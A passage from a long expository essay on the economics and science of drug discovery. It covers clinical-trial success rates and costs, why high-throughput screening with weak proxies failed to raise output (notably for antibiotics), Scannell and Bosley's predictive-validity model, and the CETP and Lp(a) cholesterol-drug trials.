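Suppose that 50% of candidates pass Phase I, 30% pass Phase II, 60% pass Phase III and 90% pass regulatory review. These are round numbers close to the industry averages. The likelihood of approval is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.081

so a company needs 1 ÷ 0.081, or about 12, entrants for each approved drug. About six of them reach Phase II and two reach Phase III. The table combines these numbers with the corrected costs from DiMasi's first study.

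| Phase | Candidates entering per approval | Cost per candidate (2000 dollars) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12.3 | $15 million | $188 million |
| II | 6.2 | $24 million | $145 million |
| III | 1.9 | $85 million | $157 million |
| All | | | $490 million |

The successful drug's own trials cost $124 million, so about three quarters of the money goes to candidates that fail. If costs in each phase rose in line with DiMasi's later total of $340 million, one approval would cost around $1.3 billion in 2013 dollars.

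Suppose the company finds twice as many candidates of the same quality. It can get twice as many drugs by spending twice as much on trials, so the cost per drug doesn't change. If instead it finds a better proxy that raises the Phase II pass rate from 30% to 60%, it needs only six entrants per approval, and the trials for each approval cost a third less. The saving is less than half because the company still has to run the same number of Phase III trials per approval.

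If the three phases take one, two and three years, including setup, the twelve entrants require about 30 candidate-years of testing. With enough money, a company can test all twelve in parallel, but the successful one still needs six years, plus the review.

*Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* gives similar numbers, with 8.5 Phase I trials, 5.1 Phase II trials and 1.8 Phase III trials per approved product. Real companies run many more. The 18 companies in Schuhmacher's sample ran 30 Phase I, 20 Phase II and 23 Phase III trials for each new drug, because one candidate often needs several trials per phase and companies keep testing drugs that are already on sale. The twelve entrants in the example are therefore best understood as programs, each with its own set of trials.

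### Failures, waiting and the cost of a whole drug

Estimates of the cost of an approved drug also include laboratory and animal work, and usually the cost of capital, which is the return the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere until the drug reached the market. At 10.5% a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71, and one spent five years before counts as $1.65.

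Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, separate these costs for drugs developed between 2000 and 2018. In 2018 dollars, developing a successful drug cost $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including failures and $879.3 million including both failures and the cost of capital. The successful drug's own development made up 20% of that last figure, failures 39% and the cost of capital 41%.

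DiMasi's 2016 estimate was much higher, at $1.4 billion in cash and $2.56 billion with the cost of capital. Both figures include the cost of failed candidates. The difference between them is the cost of capital, which makes up 45% of the larger figure, although *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* attributes the difference to failures. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million and a range from $318 million to $2.8 billion. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion of research spending per new drug at large companies.

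The estimates differ far more in the total cost than in its makeup. In both Sertkaya's and DiMasi's figures, more than 40% of the cost comes from tying up money for years. In Sertkaya's, two thirds of the cash is spent on candidates that fail. Slow or inaccurate testing doesn't account for all of this, because some of the wait is for laboratory work and regulatory review, and some failures are commercial. Even so, faster trials and better choices of what to test could save far more than cheaper chemistry.

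### What a company learns for its money

A trial result is an estimate of how much a drug helps, at one dose or a few, in the kind of patients who enrolled. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) distinguish three things: the effect a trial measures, the drug's true effect under the trial's conditions, and the drug's real medical and commercial potential. The first differs from the second because of chance, and the second differs from the third when the trial measures something that matters little in practice, such as the protein in K-17 patients' urine.

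In one worked example, most drugs have some benefit, but the trial measures it with noise and the threshold for passing is fairly strict. About 39% of the drugs pass. It follows from the example's numbers that around half of the drugs that fail have some real effect, though it is often too small to matter.

The pass rate stays at 39% whether or not the measured effect is related to the drug's real potential. Mellnik and Scannell compare two Phase II trials that cost the same and take equally long. In one, patients on placebo also improve a lot, which makes the result hard to interpret. The other tracks a marker causally tied to the disease that doesn't respond to placebo. The two drugs may be equally likely to pass, but a pass in the second trial is much better evidence of the drug's potential. A rise in the industry's success rates could therefore mean better drugs, easier tests or less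 ambitious targets.

A negative result is even harder to learn from because it may not show what went wrong, as with K-17. Teslo distinguishes large trials, which mainly test whether a treatment works, from small early ones, where researchers can study how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Small trials are quicker, and researchers often learn more per patient from them, but they rarely last long enough to show whether a drug reduces kidney failure or hip fractures.

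### How many candidates people can test

Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025, 11% fewer than the year before. Companies terminated another 1,002. The think tank ITIF (2024) reports that industry started almost 49,000 trials between 2014 and 2023, or about 4,900 a year, including roughly 2,000 Phase I trials in a typical recent year.

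Probably 500 to 1,000 new molecules enter human testing each year, which is much smaller than the number of trials. The companies in Schuhmacher's study ran about four Phase I trials per active ingredient, and at that rate 2,000 trials would cover 500 molecules. Small companies probably run fewer trials on each molecule, which would raise the number. Estimating from approvals gives a similar range. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025. That many launches would require about 550 entrants a year if 14.3% succeed, or 790 if 10% do. This second estimate is rough because the substances launched in 2025 entered trials around a decade earlier.

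K-17's company tested half a million compounds against its enzyme in a single screen. At the current rate, the industry would need at least 500 years to test that many in people.

This capacity can change. Trial starts peaked during the pandemic, and companies could pay for more trials or use simpler designs. More money would do less to increase the number of successive rounds. Animal and laboratory work before the first human dose takes about a year, and Phases I and II take about three more under the assumptions above. If the next molecule were ready as soon as the results arrived, a decade would fit two full rounds and part of a third. With three years of chemistry between rounds, as for K-17, it would fit only one full round and part of another.

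Reaching approval takes even longer. Schuhmacher and colleagues put it at eight to ten years from the first human dose. IQVIA reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, and that the gaps between successive trials had grown by three months. A team that waits for Phase III results before designing its next drug gets about one attempt per decade, however fast the design work is.

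## High-throughput screening: far more candidates, scored by weaker tests

Companies can test only a few molecules in people, so it matters a great deal which ones they pick. In the 1990s the industry tried to pick better by screening far more molecules. The supply of candidates grew enormously within two decades, which gives a fairly direct way to check whether a shortage of candidates had been limiting drug discovery. The check is imperfect because companies also changed how they scored the candidates.

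### From infected mice to purified proteins

Before the 1990s, chemists typically made a few molecules, tested them in animals with something like the human disease, and used the results to decide what to make next. Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug this way in Germany in the 1930s. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) describes how he tested perhaps a few hundred dyes against streptococcus bacteria in laboratory cultures and in infected mice. In 1932 one dye protected the mice but did nothing in the cultures, because the body converts it into the active substance. Tests in cultures alone would have missed it. Doctors later treated patients with Prontosil, a chemical relative of that dye.

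High-throughput screening, the method K-17's imaginary developers started with, tests compounds on a purified protein instead of a mouse. Robots add a different compound to each of thousands of tiny wells, and a detector records which compounds stick to the protein or block it.

Scannell and Bosley collected figures on how much more efficient the early steps became. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations at once, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure, which helps chemists design molecules to fit it, takes less than a thousandth of the labor it took in the 1960s.

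Yet the success rate in clinical trials did not rise, and Scannell and Bosley think it has fallen since the 1970s. Even a constant rate would be puzzling, because choosing from a larger pool should help at least a little. Either the extra candidates helped very little, or something else got worse at the same time.

### Seventy screens for new antibiotics

The new method looked ideal for finding antibiotics. By the mid-1990s, researchers could read a bacterium's whole genome and look for genes that many dangerous species need to survive and that people lack. A drug that blocked the protein made by such a gene might kill the bacteria without harming the patient.

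GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) ran 70 of these screens between 1995 and 2001, mostly on isolated enzymes, according to *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development*, a set of slides by the company's head of research, Vallance (2014). David Payne and colleagues at GSK published the results in 2007. Scannell and colleagues count 67 screens, probably because they leave out a few on whole bacteria, and report that each covered up to 500,000 compounds. The screens yielded 16 hits (compounds with some real effect on the target) and five leads (compounds good enough for chemists to develop further). None led to a broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people.

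Other companies did no better. Vallance reports four leads from 62 screens at Pfizer, and AMR.Solutions' *Antibacterial discovery is hard really really hard* (2024) lists another 65 screens at AstraZeneca alongside GSK's. Payne's team also found that 34 companies had run more than 125 antibacterial screens on 60 targets without producing a credible development candidate. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) points out that Domagk had found a drug among a few hundred dyes, while modern libraries totaling ten million compounds had yielded nothing.

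The most likely explanation is that a compound's ability to block an isolated enzyme poorly predicts whether it will cure an infection. In a screening well, the compound meets the enzyme directly, but in a patient it first has to enter a living bacterium, which may have pumps that expel it. Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes many of the most resistant hospital infections, also have a double membrane, which GARDP (2026), a nonprofit that develops antibiotics, describes as a formidable obstacle. At a workshop of the US National Academies, a speaker named Shaw noted that screens for enzyme activity and screens for killing bacteria often gave conflicting results. Some of the targets may also have been wrong, since a gene that bacteria need in a laboratory dish may matter less inside an infected animal. Domagk's tests in mice covered all of these factors at once, without anyone having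 to understand them.

But the compounds may have contributed to the failure as much as the test did. Shaw said that the new chemical libraries were designed mostly for other disease areas, and that most antibiotics break the usual rules for what a drug molecule should look like. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's choice of chemicals was narrower still. Their reply is only partly convincing, because Domagk needed a drug against one kind of bacterium at a time when doctors had almost nothing to offer, whereas GSK wanted one that would kill many kinds and compete with decades of existing antibiotics. The small screen that found Prontosil is also remembered because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the small screens of the 1930s that found nothing.

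Antibiotic researchers did at one point run short of new candidates, even though testing whether a compound killed live bacteria was still useful. According to Lewis, nearly all antibiotics in use descend from compounds discovered between the 1940s and 1960s, mostly by testing substances from soil bacteria. Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, similarly notes that researchers found almost all the classes empirically. This approach became impractical because the same compounds kept turning up and new classes were hard to spot among them.

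Returning to live bacteria has not solved the problem either. Pfizer ran 62 screens, some of them on whole cells, and only 6.5% of the 62 produced a lead, about the same as at GSK. One difficulty is that many chemicals kill bacteria simply because they are poisonous to everything. AMR.Solutions praised the design of a later GARDP screen, which used live bacteria of two highly resistant species, but its verdict of "Good try!" implies that the screen fell short.

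Antibiotics are also an extreme case. Vallance puts the industry's average success rate for finding leads at 80% across all diseases, so screening is usually good at producing molecules that act on their targets. But it did not raise the share of those molecules that helped patients, as we should expect from a search with weak proxies.

### A model of choosing by proxy

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to find out how much a weak proxy could matter. Its simplest version has a single test.

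1. Every candidate has a true value R, which is how well it would do in patients, and a proxy score Y. Across all candidates, R and Y follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ, the proxy's predictive validity.
2. The company keeps a candidate if its proxy score reaches a decision threshold, Y ≥ y.
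3. A candidate is good if its true value reaches a success threshold, R ≥ r.
4. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the kept candidates that are good:

PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

The decision threshold also represents throughput, because a company with a higher threshold must screen more candidates to find one that passes. If it keeps only scores at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, it must screen a hundred candidates for each one it keeps, and at 3.09 it must screen a thousand. Faster screening therefore helps by letting the company set a higher threshold.

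The success threshold represents how hard the problem is. It rises if regulators become stricter or if existing drugs improve.

Scannell and colleagues give an example in which one candidate in a thousand is good. If a company keeps the top one in 10,000 using a proxy with a correlation of 0.4, 5% of the candidates it keeps will be good. Raising the correlation to 0.5 doubles this to 10%. To get the same improvement with the old proxy, the company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

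The reason is that a high score on a weak proxy is mostly luck. The top one in 10,000 candidates score about 4 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.4, their true values average only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, far below the 3.09 that a one-in-a-thousand drug requires. The few that succeed are much better than most candidates with the same scores. Raising the correlation to 0.5 raises the average to 2.0, which doubles the number that reach the threshold because good candidates are in the thin upper tail.

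Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, a 0.1 increase in correlation improved the positive predictive value (PPV) more than a tenfold increase in throughput. This holds when good candidates are rare, as they are before clinical trials. The results would differ in late-stage trials, where many of the remaining drugs work.

In the model, extra screening achieves almost nothing when the correlation is close to zero, but it becomes valuable when the correlation is high. In another example from the 2022 paper, the correlation is 0.95 and one candidate in a thousand is again good. The top-scoring candidate out of 200 then has about a 20% chance of working, and the top-scoring candidate out of 600 has about a 45% chance. This is nearly as good as any test could achieve, since 600 random candidates have only a 45% chance of including a good one, so the main limit is now the number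 of candidates.

The model can also reproduce the flat success rate. Suppose a company once screened 10,000 candidates with a proxy whose correlation was 0.5, and later 400,000 with one whose correlation was 0.4. By the figures above, 10% of the candidates it chose in each period are good. A drop of 0.1 in predictive validity, which nobody at the company would have noticed, cancels out a fortyfold increase in screening.

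A higher standard for new drugs would have the same effect. If the correlation had stayed at 0.5, the fortyfold increase should have raised the success rate from 10% to about 21%. But the rate would have stayed at 10% if the standard had risen so far that only about one candidate in 4,000 was good enough, instead of one in 1,000. In this model, weaker proxies could therefore account for the disappointing results of the screening boom, but so could competition from old drugs, which was one of the four causes listed in Scannell's 2012 paper.

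### Several weak tests instead of one good one

Drug companies use a series of proxies. Scannell and Bosley compared several mediocre tests with one good test in a case where one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. A perfect test would find one good candidate for every ten screened.

| Tests in series | Correlation | Candidates screened per success | Share of good candidates found |
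|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14% |

The last column is ten divided by the number screened. The single good test also lets through a smaller share of duds than either series does. Weak tests in series are wasteful because each one rejects some good candidates, and later tests can't recover them. Domagk's dye would have been lost this way if it had had to pass a culture test before being tested in mice.

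In these examples the tests have the same correlation with each other as with the true value. How much a second test adds depends heavily on these correlations. Two tests that make different mistakes are more informative together than two that make the same ones, so it makes sense to combine a test of whether a drug works with a test of whether it is toxic. A second test can lower the PPV if it closely tracks the first but has little relation to results in patients, as may happen when a company "confirms" its cell results in a similar cell model.

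### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

A simpler calculation shows how cheap candidates compare with a better proxy when a company wants only one winner. In the joint normal model, a candidate's true value is

R = ρ × Y + noise

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. The expected true value of the best-scoring candidate out of N is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. For a normal distribution the highest of a thousand scores is about 3.24 on average, and the highest of a million is about 4.86.

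| Candidates screened | Expected true value, ρ = 0.4 | Expected true value, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

A company that screens a thousand candidates using a proxy with a correlation of 0.4 can expect its top-scoring candidate to be 1.30 standard deviations better than average. It can raise this to 1.94 either by screening a thousand times as many candidates or by finding a proxy with a correlation of 0.6.

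The returns on extra screening also shrink, whether the extra candidates come from robots, chemists or AI. At a correlation of 0.4, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds about 0.65 standard deviations to the winner's expected value, but going from a million to a billion adds only about 0.5. At that correlation, the company would need to screen about a hundred trillion candidates for the winner's *expected* value to reach 3.09, the one-in-a-thousand standard. At a correlation of 0.8, it would need about ten thousand.

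This comparison leaves out how hard each improvement was to obtain. In the 1990s, a company could buy faster screening equipment and be confident it would work. Nobody sold a way to raise a proxy's correlation from 0.4 to 0.6, and a company that thought it had found one would have struggled to prove it. An individual manager may therefore have been reasonable to choose throughput, even if better proxies were worth far more. Scannell and Bosley suspect that ease of measurement played a part, because screening rates are easy to report to senior management, while predictive validity is at best an educated guess.

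Scannell and colleagues tried to estimate the financial value of predictive validity. They treated all the work before Phase I as a single proxy and combined it with a financial model of a typical large drug company. Raising the proxy's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the expected value of each candidate entering Phase I by nearly as much as doubling the profit on every approved drug. The dollar figures depend on assumed costs and profits, so the ranking is probably more reliable, since it comes from the shape of the curves. Scannell runs a consultancy whose clients include companies that sell disease models.

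### How good disease models fall out of use

Better science should have improved proxies over time, so a decline in their average quality needs explaining. Scannell and Bosley propose that the best disease models fall out of use because they succeed. Researchers use an accurate model to find good drugs, which pass their trials and eventually become cheap generics. This leaves little reason to look for more, so research moves on to diseases with worse models. Those models stay in use because they don't produce cures and researchers have nothing better.

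Scannell and colleagues give stomach acid as an example of the first kind. Laboratory models of acid secretion led to two classes of drug that treat ulcers well, and the models then had little commercial use. Osteoporosis also fits the pattern, since it has an accurate rat model and almost no new drugs in development, but the cost of its trials would discourage companies anyway.

Stroke research shows that animal tests can also be weak proxies for results in patients. By 2007, researchers had reported some benefit in animals for at least 883 stroke treatments and had tried 97 of them in patients. Only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. One problem was timing. In 19 published animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the median delay between the stroke and the first dose was 10 minutes, compared with five hours in the failed human trials. Many of the animal studies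 were also too small or let researchers know which animals had received the drug. None of this work involved high-throughput screening, so the industry's move away from animals can't fully explain why its proxies are weak.

An analysis by Shih and colleagues, cited by Scannell and colleagues, indirectly supports the hypothesis. It covered about 10,000 drugs and found that success rates differed enormously between combinations of mechanism and disease. For instance, every drug in one acid-blocking class succeeded against duodenal ulcers, while every drug in another class failed against stroke. Good models would produce this pattern, but so would imitation, because once the first drug of its kind has worked in patients, a close copy is likely to work too, even if the animal model is poor.

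Nobody has shown that the *average* predictive validity of the models in use has fallen. That would require estimates for the models of the 1960s and for today's, and neither set exists. The hypothesis also overlaps with the idea that the best opportunities have run out. Scannell and Bosley reject the usual "low-hanging fruit" argument as vague and partly circular, but suggest that accurate disease models may be what researchers have used up. If so, researchers could in principle replace them by inventing new ones.

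Hepatitis C is the best evidence that high-throughput tests can also predict well how drugs will work in patients. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly get it to grow in cells, so they had no reliable way to tell whether a compound stopped it from multiplying. They could test compounds on isolated viral proteins, but such tests tend to predict antiviral effects in patients much less well than tests of viral growth in cells. About a decade later, researchers created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cultured human liver cells. Some replicons contain an added gene that makes the cell glow while they are copying themselves, which allows robots to screen large numbers of compounds.

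According to Scannell and colleagues, replicons were essential for discovering most of the first classes of drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly, and for refining all of them. Those drugs now cure most patients within months. The chemistry and robots of the screening boom had existed for years, and they became productive in hepatitis C once there was a good test. Replicons were less realistic than a full infection because they lacked several parts of the virus, but they kept the parts that the drugs needed to attack and gave consistent results.

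Hepatitis C was also an unusually favorable disease because it has a single known cause, and a blood test quickly shows whether a drug has removed it. A comparable model for Alzheimer's disease or most cancers would be much harder to build. Still, output rose soon after a proxy improved, which is the kind of case needed to support the evaluation-bound hypothesis.

Building good models is also less profitable than using them. Scannell and colleagues point out that a company can patent a new molecule and keep the profits, but much of the benefit of a better disease model goes to competitors. Gilead earned so much from its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir that the price became a political controversy, while the replicons that made such drugs possible are hardly known outside the field. If this is right, the shortage of good proxies has partly economic causes, and public funding or joint projects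 between companies might ease it.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

The model's biggest weakness is that hardly anyone knows the correlations, because companies don't give low-scoring candidates to patients. Scannell and colleagues compare Domagk's mice with the screens of the 1990s using illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.2, chosen because they fit the outcome. With those values, the best of 200 compounds has about a 10% chance of working and the best of ten million about 2%. The history is therefore possible under the model, but it would be circular to treat the fit as evidence that the correlations really were 0.8 and 0.2.

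Small differences in correlation would be hard to detect even with full access to patients. By the standard formula, reliably telling a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5 takes about a thousand drugs for each proxy, and Scannell and Bosley estimate that about a thousand drug molecules have been approved in total. The differences that matter most to the search are therefore mostly too small to measure. This also makes it easy to blame any failure on low predictive validity after the fact.

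Scannell and colleagues accept that precise measurement isn't feasible and suggest easier ways to reduce the uncertainty. In diseases with many old drugs, researchers can test known successes and failures in a model to see whether it separates them. Some have done this for liver toxicity and cancer cell lines. For other diseases, experts can compare a model with the human disease on features such as genetics, symptoms, dosing and response to existing drugs. For Alzheimer's mouse models, this comparison might take several weeks to set up and then a week or two per model. The paper reports that fewer than a third of 28 dossiers for drugs entering Phase I contained any justification for the choice of animal model, so even a rough assessment would often be an improvement.

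The 2022 paper also broadens what the correlation covers. Scannell and Bosley had left out random error from small samples, which a company can reduce by repeating the experiment. The later version includes it because random error also affects whether a company should believe a result. The 2022 paper counts human judgment as a proxy too, so a committee that has good data but decides on the basis of office politics has lower predictive validity than the data.

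### When one correlation is not enough

Using a single value of ρ assumes that a proxy is equally informative for every kind of candidate and patient. This assumption can be misleading, as cancer research shows. From the 1940s to the 1990s, researchers developed most cancer drugs using fast-growing tumor cells. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The resulting drugs cured some childhood leukemias and testicular cancers but did much less for most patients with slow-growing tumors. The cells may have been an excellent proxy for the cancers that were cured and a poor one for slow-growing tumors, in which case an average ρ would have been inaccurate for both.

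The normal distribution is another simplification. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often, but not always, similar. The extremes matter most because a large screen finds its winners there. If a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, as penicillin was, a very large search could be worth more than the normal distribution implies. But the highest scores in a real screen may be false positives, such as compounds that stick to proteins indiscriminately or interfere with the detector. A larger screen could then produce a worse winner, which can't happen in the joint normal model as long as the correlation is positive.

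Scannell and Bosley also deliberately take the pool of candidates as given in their model, although they acknowledge that the proportion of good candidates at the start matters. For antibiotics, this omits one of the main competing explanations, which is that the libraries may have suited other diseases better.

### Learning from one round to the next

The model selects the best candidates from a fixed collection, whereas K-17's chemists used the results of each round to decide what to make next. Scannell's 2012 paper argued that a slow search of this kind can do better than a fast search through a static library. A search guided by its own results can move towards molecules that even a library of millions doesn't include.

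A small extension of the best-of-N calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a chemist starts with an average molecule and makes ten variants, whose true values vary half as much as those of random compounds. The highest of ten normal scores averages 1.54. If the proxy's correlation among the variants is 0.6, the best-scoring one should improve on its parent by

0.6 × 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.46 standard deviations

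After five rounds and only 50 molecules, the total improvement is 2.3. The best of a thousand random compounds, chosen with an equally good proxy, averages 1.94. Real improvements would not keep adding up this steadily, because chemists eventually run out of easy changes and a change that helps one property often harms another.

Iteration also doesn't correct a proxy that is consistently wrong unless the rounds include a test that can reveal the mistake. Binding to K-17's enzyme would be such a proxy if the enzyme had no role in kidney disease.

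In practice, companies combine screening with iteration, as the company behind K-17 did. The 1990s mainly changed the test that guided the early rounds. Chemists had been testing each set of molecules in animals, so every round gave them some information about absorption, toxicity and effects on the disease. Switching to a purified protein let them complete many more rounds, but they learned mostly about binding and left the other properties until later.

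GSK also used the slower approach in its antibiotic work. In 1998 it began a program on compounds that block an enzyme bacteria use to manage their DNA. Vallance describes a series of molecules that were excellent at killing bacteria but ran into one safety problem after another. Early work focused on risks to the heart, and later compounds raised concerns about genetic damage and harm to the liver, testes and eyes. GSK dropped three named compounds. The fourth, gepotidacin, passed three months of toxicity testing, and the FDA approved it in 2025, 27 years after the program began.

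## CETP and IGF-1R inhibitors: many drugs testing the same idea

GSK's chemists could keep replacing failed molecules because blocking their target enzyme does kill bacteria. When the target is wrong, the next molecule fails for the same reason as the last. Companies ran this risk with two classes of drugs, CETP inhibitors for preventing heart attacks and IGF-1R inhibitors for treating cancer. In both classes, chemists made several molecules that acted on the target as intended, but patients mostly did no better.

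### Four attempts to raise HDL cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particles. LDL particles deposit it in artery walls, while HDL particles can carry it back to the liver. Among people with the same LDL cholesterol, those with higher HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP should raise HDL and may also lower LDL.

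A blood test shows these changes within weeks. To find out whether patients have fewer heart attacks, a company needs an outcome trial, which follows thousands of people for years and counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Four companies each ran one, mostly in patients already taking statins.

| Drug and company | Trial | Patients | Median follow-up | Rise in HDL | Fall in LDL | Result against placebo |
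|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, Pfizer | ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | 1.5 years | 72% | 25% | 25% more cardiovascular events, 58% more deaths |
| Dalcetrapib, Roche | dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | 2.6 years | 31–40% | Almost none | No difference |
| Evacetrapib, Eli Lilly | ACCELERATE | 12,092 | 2.2 years | 133% | 31% | No difference |
| Anacetrapib, Merck | REVEAL | 30,449 | 4.1 years | 104% | 18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 9% fewer major coronary events |

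Pfizer stopped its trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on placebo. The final count was 93 deaths against 59. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt. Cholesterol tests could not have revealed either problem. The trial therefore left open whether CETP was a bad target or torcetrapib was a bad molecule, and other companies had good reason to try molecules without these side effects.

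Dalcetrapib had almost no effect on blood pressure or LDL, which made Roche's trial a fairly clean test of raising HDL. Roche stopped it in May 2012 because the two groups were having heart attacks and strokes at about the same rate. HDL cholesterol may mostly be a sign of good health, since people with high levels tend to be leaner and are less likely to have diabetes. In addition, the blood test measures how much cholesterol HDL particles contain, which may be only weakly related to how much they remove from arteries.

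Researchers later noticed that patients with one genetic variant seemed to have benefited from dalcetrapib, so they ran another trial in 6,147 people with that variant. Events were 12% less frequent on the drug, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Lilly began enrolling patients for evacetrapib five months after Roche gave up. It had a reasonable argument for going ahead, because evacetrapib also lowered LDL, which is a much better established cause of heart disease. Kausik Ray, who has led several large cholesterol trials, gives the usual relationship as 22% fewer events for each 38 mg/dL reduction in LDL, in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. LDL was about 29 mg/dL lower on evacetrapib than on placebo, so the expected reduction in events was

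1 − 0.78^(29/38) ≈ 17%

12.9% of patients on evacetrapib had an event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. The trial may have been too short to show a benefit, since the benefits of lower LDL take time to build up. Standard blood tests can also overstate how much CETP inhibitors lower LDL, because the drugs change the makeup of the particles.

Merck's trial was twice as large and lasted almost twice as long. Anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced the cholesterol in all other particles by 17 mg/dL. If Ray's rule applies to that reduction, it predicts about 10% fewer events, and the trial showed 9% fewer. HDL therefore need not have contributed to the small benefit. Merck decided not to apply for approval. The drug also had the drawback of remaining in body fat for years.

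Blocking CETP can therefore help patients, but probably not for the reason that first attracted companies to it. Finding this out took about 73,000 patients and 13 years.

### Obicetrapib: approval before the outcome trial

The Dutch company NewAmsterdam Pharma developed another CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, to lower LDL. In July 2026 a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended approving it. It was the first CETP inhibitor to get that far, after two decades of failure (European Biotechnology, *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*). The European Commission approved it in September and the UK regulator, the MHRA, in November.

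These approvals rest on a surrogate endpoint. EMA's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) describes the drug's benefit as lower LDL cholesterol in two 52-week trials. MHRA's *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026) reports the reductions as 36% and 33% compared with placebo. Neither regulator lists fewer heart attacks as a benefit. According to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia* (2026), a summary of a company filing, the Commission requires further evidence after approval, including the final results of the outcome trial PREVAIL.

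PREVAIL has no results yet. NewAmsterdam Pharma started the trial in March 2022, enrolled more than 9,500 patients and expects an interim result in early 2027 (NewAmsterdam Pharma, 2026). If the trial continues after that, it should finish by the end of 2027.

So far there are only hints that obicetrapib prevents cardiovascular events. In BROADWAY, one of the two LDL trials, patients on the drug had 21% fewer events after a year. The difference became statistically significant only when the company added data from the other trial, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. Patients started with LDL of around 100 mg/dL, so by Ray's rule a one-third reduction should eventually prevent about 19% of events. Getting the full benefit within a year would be unusually fast, which suggests that obicetrapib helps in other ways or that the early result was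 partly luck. Ray's rule also predicted a benefit for evacetrapib that never appeared.

The company's executives were also encouraged by a lower event rate than expected in PREVAIL's second year. The data were blinded and combined the drug and placebo groups, so the low rate may only mean that the patients were healthier than expected. During the trial the company also widened the primary endpoint to count all procedures to open blocked heart arteries, instead of only urgent ones. This gives the trial more events to analyze, but doctors have more discretion over when to do a non-urgent procedure.

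Investors seem to have been wary of LDL as a surrogate. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports that NewAmsterdam's share price fell after two trials of obicetrapib met their LDL goals. The price rose by more than 40% when the company released the first data on cardiovascular events.

### A new failure with Lp(a)

In November 2026 researchers reported another large gap between a surrogate and patient outcomes. The surrogate was Lp(a), a particle similar to LDL that genetic studies had supported as a cause of heart disease. The drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78% in a seven-year trial of more than 8,300 patients, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports no change in the time to a heart attack, stroke, urgent artery procedure or cardiovascular death.

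Ray told Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause. He suggests that treatment might need to last longer, start before patients have heart disease, or focus on people with even higher levels or other uncontrolled risks. Any of these could be right, but finding out would take another large trial. Before pelacarsen's results came out, Amgen and Lilly had already committed to much the same idea by starting outcome trials of their own Lp(a) drugs.

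NewAmsterdam also had a stake in the result, because obicetrapib lowers Lp(a) by 45–50%. Before the results came out, its chief scientist, John Kastelein, said that a positive result could strengthen the case for obicetrapib, but that a negative one "doesn't matter much for us". Taken literally, these claims are inconsistent. If success would have made a benefit from obicetrapib more likely, failure must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly, since the company attributes most of the expected benefit to lowering LDL.

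LDL is a more trustworthy surrogate because the evidence for it comes from different kinds of drugs. Ray notes that lowering LDL through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events, and it is unlikely that all five worked for some unrelated reason. This is why he is comfortable with enlicitide, a cholesterol pill that won approval in July 2026 before its outcome trial had finished. But a drug can lower LDL and still harm patients through its other effects, as torcetrapib did.

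### Sixteen drugs against one cancer receptor

The insulin-like growth factor 1 receptor (IGF-1R) is a protein on the surface of cells that helps them grow and survive. Laboratory work suggested that many tumors depend on it. Trastuzumab, an antibody against a different growth receptor, had already succeeded in breast cancer, which made drugs against IGF-1R look promising.

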